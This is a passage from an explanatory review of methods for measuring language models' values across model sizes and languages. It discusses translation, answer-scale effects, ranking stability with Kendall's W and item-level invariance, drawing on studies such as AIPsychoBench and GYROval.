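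| Benevolence rises | The trend survives all these checks, and models' advice and decisions change with it |

For example, if control items show that a small model uses the content 30% of the time, its score of 3.8 implies a benevolence of 3.5 + (3.8 − 3.5) / 0.3 = 4.5. The estimate is unreliable when the share is low, because any error in the score is also divided by that share. The score can't be corrected at all if the model never uses the content.

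Researchers can use a language model's choices to estimate its preferences and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for social and environmental preferences. Its statistical model assumes that a language model usually favours options with higher utility but sometimes picks one at random. The study also compares preferences from 15 choice tasks with those inferred from strategic games. Favouring the first option isn't a random error, so a researcher studying the trend with size would need to add a term for it and then test whether the utilities still differ between small and large models.

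The behavioural evidence so far is mixed. In the three families in the earlier table, the larger model's PVQ ranking matched its favoured replies better than the smaller model's did, and in two of them recognition of the value items hadn't changed. In a fourth family, GPT-OSS, the match was almost the same at both sizes (0.26 and 0.27). This is weak evidence that value questionnaires become more informative as models grow, for reasons other than recognition of the items. But the match would change in the same direction in all four families by chance one time in eight, and on the Big Five it improved in two families and worsened in the other two.

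## Does a model have different values in different languages?

Researchers can ask the same model the same question in two languages. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) did this in English and Chinese in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* and found that the answers could express different cultural values, although they stayed fairly consistent within each language. Later studies with newer models and more languages have often found such differences too, but it is harder to say what they mean.

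Suppose a model averages 5.2 on benevolence in English and 4.7 in Arabic. It may really behave differently in Arabic, because it learned the two languages from different texts. If so, it would also give less caring advice to people who write in Arabic.

The translated items may instead differ in meaning from the originals. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) compared the official Spanish version of a 62-item political questionnaire with the English original and flagged ten items whose meaning had changed.

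The model may also use the answer scale differently across languages. The Arabic for "very much like me" may be a stronger phrase than the English, or the model may favour different numbers in Arabic text. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for a tendency to agree, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In English, the models leaned towards "no", whereas people tend to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no", so researchers need to estimate this bias for each model as well as each language.

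Some comparisons change the model and the language at the same time. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) includes a comparison of models that each answer in their "native" language. If a Chinese model answering in Chinese differs from an American model answering in English, the difference could come from either the model or the language.

### A design that separates the explanations

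In a crossed design, researchers change one part of the test at a time. For example, they can combine English and Arabic items with English and Arabic answer labels.

| | English labels | Arabic labels |
|---|---|---|
| English items | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Arabic items | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Switching the answer labels lowers the score by 0.4 and switching the items lowers it by only 0.1, so most of the gap between 5.2 and 4.7 comes from the answer scale. If the items had caused most of the gap, the researcher would still need to find out whether translation changed their meaning or the model behaves differently in Arabic.

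The next table shows what each explanation predicts when it is the only cause of the gap.

| Test | Model behaves differently | Items changed meaning | Scale used differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a second, independent translation | Gap stays | Gap changes | Gap stays |
| Translate the Arabic items back and ask them in English | Gap disappears | Gap remains | Gap disappears |
| Keep the items in English and use Arabic labels | Little or no gap | No gap | Gap remains |
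| Have the model advise users or choose actions | Gap appears there too | No gap | No gap |

Real results will be less tidy, partly because back-translation has problems too. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), which concerns tests of ability, lists three: the second translation can add errors, it can produce unnatural English, and some topics are harder to translate back than others. Any of these could change a score even if the Arabic items were perfect. The scenarios in the last row also need translating, so they need back-translation as well.

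Researchers can also vary the language in which the model reasons. According to *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), most cross-lingual evaluations either change the question and reasoning languages together or vary only the prompt. A model that judges an Arabic dilemma differently might do so because of how it reads the Arabic text or how it reasons in Arabic.

Statistical corrections can deal with part of the scale problem. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) uses two moral questionnaires in English and Chinese, and pairs each language with an assigned Chinese, American or unspecified nationality. It then rescales the ratings in each condition to have the same average and spread. Unlike centring, rescaling also removes differences in how widely a model spreads its ratings, but it doesn't remove a bias in particular items.

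### Which explanations can AIPsychoBench exclude?

*AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 21 questionnaires in eight languages: English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. The 777 questions form 112 subscales, which mostly concern personality, interests and styles of thinking rather than values. In 43 subscales, scores in other languages differed from the English score by 5% to 20.2%.

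These percentages are shares of the highest possible score. On a five-point scale, 5% is a quarter of a point and 20.2% is about one point. The largest deviation was in Arabic, on a subscale that measures how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love.

| Language | Subscale | Average deviation from English |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Self-worth based on God's love | +20.2% |
| Arabic | Interest in religious activities | +6.7% |
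| Japanese | Emotional side of perfectionism | +9.1% |
| Japanese | Fear of failure | +7.5% |
| Japanese | Optimism | −6.4% |
| Russian | Extraversion | +8.2% |
| French | Preference for a hierarchical style of thinking | −6.0% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the larger deviations, because the researchers set the temperature to zero and averaged five runs. A general tendency to choose higher numbers can't explain the Japanese results, since optimism fell while perfectionism and fear of failure rose. Answers in Arabic were more religious on two separate questionnaires, so a single badly translated item isn't the whole explanation.

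The design can't separate the three explanations any further. Xie and colleagues machine-translated the questionnaires and the prompt, and told the models to answer in the test language. Two researchers checked a sample of the translations, but nobody back-translated them or made a second translation. A model might express more religious attitudes in Arabic, or the Arabic items might sound more like conventional statements of faith that people rarely reject.

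The smaller deviations call for particular caution. To reduce refusals, the researchers asked the models to play someone taking a psychological test. Adding this prompt alone changed scores by 4% or more on 26 of the 112 subscales, and the reported language deviations start at 5%.

Contreras cites the deviations as violations of measurement invariance, but different averages alone don't establish a violation. Showing whether the items work differently would require an invariance test.

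### What happens when the translation changes?

Levy Yeyati and colleagues come closer to a crossed design, though they measured political orientation rather than values. They gave the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, to five models in English, Spanish and French. Each model answered every statement four times, each time in a separate conversation. The researchers then repeated the test with independent machine translations of the English text. They also tested paraphrases in all three languages, made by translating each version into German and back.

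The table shows how far each model's economic score moved between English and Spanish. A positive number means the model scored further right in Spanish.

| Model | Official translation | Independent translation | Both languages paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
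| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

Across both axes and all pairs of languages, 13 shifts had been robust to the choice of questions. With the independent translation, 12 of them kept their direction and remained robust. Leaving out the ten Spanish items whose meaning had changed didn't reverse any of the robust Spanish–English shifts. Errors in the official translations therefore can't explain most of the result.

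The paraphrases had a larger effect. With them, GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right in Spanish, and Qwen-2.5, which had not moved before, moved to the left. Much of this probably comes from the English version. Rewording the English statements moved four models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, which makes their Spanish scores look further left by comparison. For these models, changing the English wording affected scores about as much as changing the language.

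A second Spanish translation doesn't control for any unusual response a model has to a particular English phrase, because both translations are compared with the same English original. Researchers should paraphrase the original as well as retranslate it.

Results also differed between languages on another political questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, but in a different pattern. Mistral Large again moved to the left in Spanish, while GPT-3.5 did not move to the right again. The evidence that results depend on language in general is much stronger than the evidence that a particular model is more right-wing in Spanish. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did not test the answer labels separately from the statements, so they can't tell how much of the dependence comes from the answer scale.

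### Does the ranking of models survive translation?

Models may rank in the same order even if their scores change with language. *GYROval*, the September 2026 benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, was designed to test this. Its 224 scenarios cover every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight narrower values, four for each of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. The roles are advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf and judging what somebody else did. The score on each axis is the share of choices at its secular or emancipative end.

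Twenty models answered each scenario in English at least 30 times at temperature zero. Eleven of them also answered the scenarios in Russian translation and repeated the English test at the temperature their developers recommend.

The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here n is the number of models and m the number of rankings. To find S, the researcher adds up each model's ranks, subtracts the average total from each model's total, and sums the squared differences. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in English and 2, 1, 3, 4 in Russian. Their totals are 3, 3, 6 and 8, with an average of 5, so S is 4 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 18. W is then 12 × 18 / (4 × 60) = 0.9.

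Identical rankings give a W of 1. Unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m rather than 0, where m is the number of rankings, because some models will have similar ranks by luck. For two languages, that average is 0.5. Didenko and colleagues therefore generated 20,000 sets of random rankings and calculated W for each. With two rankings of 11 models, only 5% of the random sets exceeded 0.764, so a W above that is unlikely if the rankings are unrelated.

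| What changed | Rankings compared | W, emancipative axis | W, secular axis | Threshold from random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.373 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.219 |
| Language | 2 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.764 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.76 |

The values of W in different rows aren't comparable, because the average W for random rankings depends on m. The average rank correlation, (mW − 1) / (m − 1), can be compared across rows. On the emancipative axis it is 0.90 across languages and 0.65 across roles, and on the secular axis it is 0.79 and 0.35. The order of the models therefore changed much less across languages than across roles. One model, T-Lite, ranged from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis depending on its role.

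Agreeing more than random rankings would is a low standard, so the researchers also compared the results with perfect stability. Rankings from two halves of the repeated runs in the same language typically agreed perfectly. English and Russian rankings agreed clearly less, so language did change the order somewhat. The result is also less certain than the high values of W suggest, because two of the 11 models gave identical answers in English and may be the same model.

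The shifts of more than 20% of the scale came from changes of role or theme, not language. The average score across all models was 0.57 when models acted as agents and 0.80 when they judged someone else. Switching to Russian moved a model's score by only about 0.03 on average, and by at most 0.071, for DeepSeek v3.2 on the secular axis.

When each answer counted as one observation, these small shifts were statistically significant in 11 of the 22 comparisons after correction for multiple testing, but none were significant when each scenario counted as one observation. The second analysis is more convincing for a claim about values, because repeated answers to the same scenario aren't independent.

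Ten of the 11 models became more emancipative in Russian. This could be a real change in behaviour that they share, or the translation could have made some emancipative options sound slightly better. The translation is worth checking because one Russian scenario has fewer than a third as many words as the English version, while the average is about nine tenths. Without a second translation, the design can't distinguish the two explanations.

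### Why a stable ranking says little about levels

Suppose three models score 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 in English and 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 in Russian. Their order is the same, so W is 1, even though every score is 0.20 higher in Russian. A researcher could say that the third model is the most emancipative of the three by this measure in both languages. But the matching order isn't evidence that the models are more emancipative in Russian, or that a score of 0.75 means the same in both languages.

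Rank agreement is therefore a weaker standard than scalar invariance. Didenko and colleagues make this distinction and reject the claim that their scores are invariant across conditions. Even the ranking may partly reflect a preference for whichever option came second, because the options always appeared in the same order.

*GYROval* also has no human baseline. If Russian and English speakers had answered the scenarios, researchers could check whether the translated items work the same way for people in both languages, and whether a shift of 0.07 is large compared with the differences between the two groups.

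A ranking is most likely to stay the same across languages when the differences between models are much larger than the changes in their scores from one language to another. The 20 models in *GYROval* ranged from 0.55 to 0.84, so shifts of about 0.03 seldom matter except between models with similar scores. In the political study, the three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of each other on the economic axis in English, but GPT-3.5 moved by 4.8 points in French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order when the researchers switched from English to Spanish or French.

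One model can strongly affect such results. In Spanish, Mistral Large moved from the furthest right of the five models to the furthest left. The other four kept their order, yet Kendall's W for these two economic rankings is exactly 0.5, the average for random rankings. With so few models, researchers should report which ones moved.

Didenko and colleagues had reached a different result in 2025, when they tested six models in five languages on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The same model often varied more between languages than different models did within one language. The researchers mainly attribute the contrast to the newer benchmark's more detailed scenarios. That is plausible, because a detailed scenario leaves less for the model to fill in from context the language suggests. But the value framework, the models and the languages also changed, so it is unclear which change mattered.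 Putting both sets of questions to the same models in the same languages would show whether the questions explain the contrast.

### Do individual items work the same way in translation?

A ranking combines many items and can hide changes in how each one behaves. In November 2026, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) examined individual items, though in tests of ability rather than values. It used 102 models' answers to 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models' answers to general-knowledge questions in seven languages.

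For each language, they estimated every question's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. On the mathematics problems, the average correlation between languages was 0.48 for difficulty rankings but only about 0.10 for discrimination. How well a problem separates strong models from weak ones in English therefore barely predicts how well it does so in another language.

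Within each language, two halves of the models gave similar discrimination estimates, so noise doesn't seem to be the main reason the rankings differ between languages. Since discrimination corresponds to a loading, this result is a warning about metric invariance. It is not a formal test, because two sets of loadings can rank differently even when they are nearly equal.

Dhar and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning, using the quarter of the questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. They conclude that the instability comes from specific items and not from a language-wide effect. Their evidence against a language-wide effect is the weaker part of this conclusion, because the anchors remove any shift that all the items share.

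Value items might be less comparable across languages than mathematics problems. Science questions varied less in difficulty between languages than other questions did, which suggests that culturally neutral content is more comparable. But value items have no right answers, so comprehension errors may affect them differently. Researchers could test this by giving translated PVQ portraits to a similarly large set of models.

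### Languages with less training data

Broader studies of political questionnaires disagree about how much language matters. Helwe and colleagues, as described by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, tested 15 models in 33 languages. A model's scores varied about two and a half times as widely when the language changed as when it was assigned different nationalities. The study used machine translation, which may have exaggerated the effect in languages that software translates badly. Weeber and colleagues found very few differences between five Western European languages. They tested only the six most robust of the 15 models they screened, which may have excluded the models most affected by language.

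A model may seem to have different values in a language only because it understands that language less well. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas about 12 Chinese social values, such as patriotism, justice and friendliness. Each dilemma offers an action that upholds the value and one that sacrifices it for short-term or personal gain. The table shows how strongly four models agreed with the actions that uphold the values, out of 100, in four of the six languages tested.

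| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| LLaMA-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Mistral-7B supported Chinese values least when it answered in Chinese. One would expect the opposite if answering in a language simply made a model favor that culture's values. Mistral-7B learned mainly from English text, so it may often have misunderstood the Chinese dilemmas. If it averages 50 when it ignores a dilemma's content and 88.1 when it uses that content, it would score 63.6 by using the content about 36% of the time. Control items in each language would help test this explanation.

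Something similar may have happened in Hindi, although the evidence is less clear. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 models in five languages and found that their responses mostly expressed secular and self-expression values. In Hindi, however, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. This shift appeared in the responses the models generated, so a change in behaviour is more plausible here than in a study that relies only on rating scales.

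Scoring open replies is another difficulty in languages with little training data. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used a judge model to score replies that software had translated into English. For most languages, these scores closely matched scores of the original replies, but the match was slightly worse in Zulu. The translated Zulu scenarios also lost more of their original wording than the others when software translated them back into English. A researcher who finds that a model values human rights less in Zulu would therefore need Zulu speakers to check both the scenarios and the scoring.
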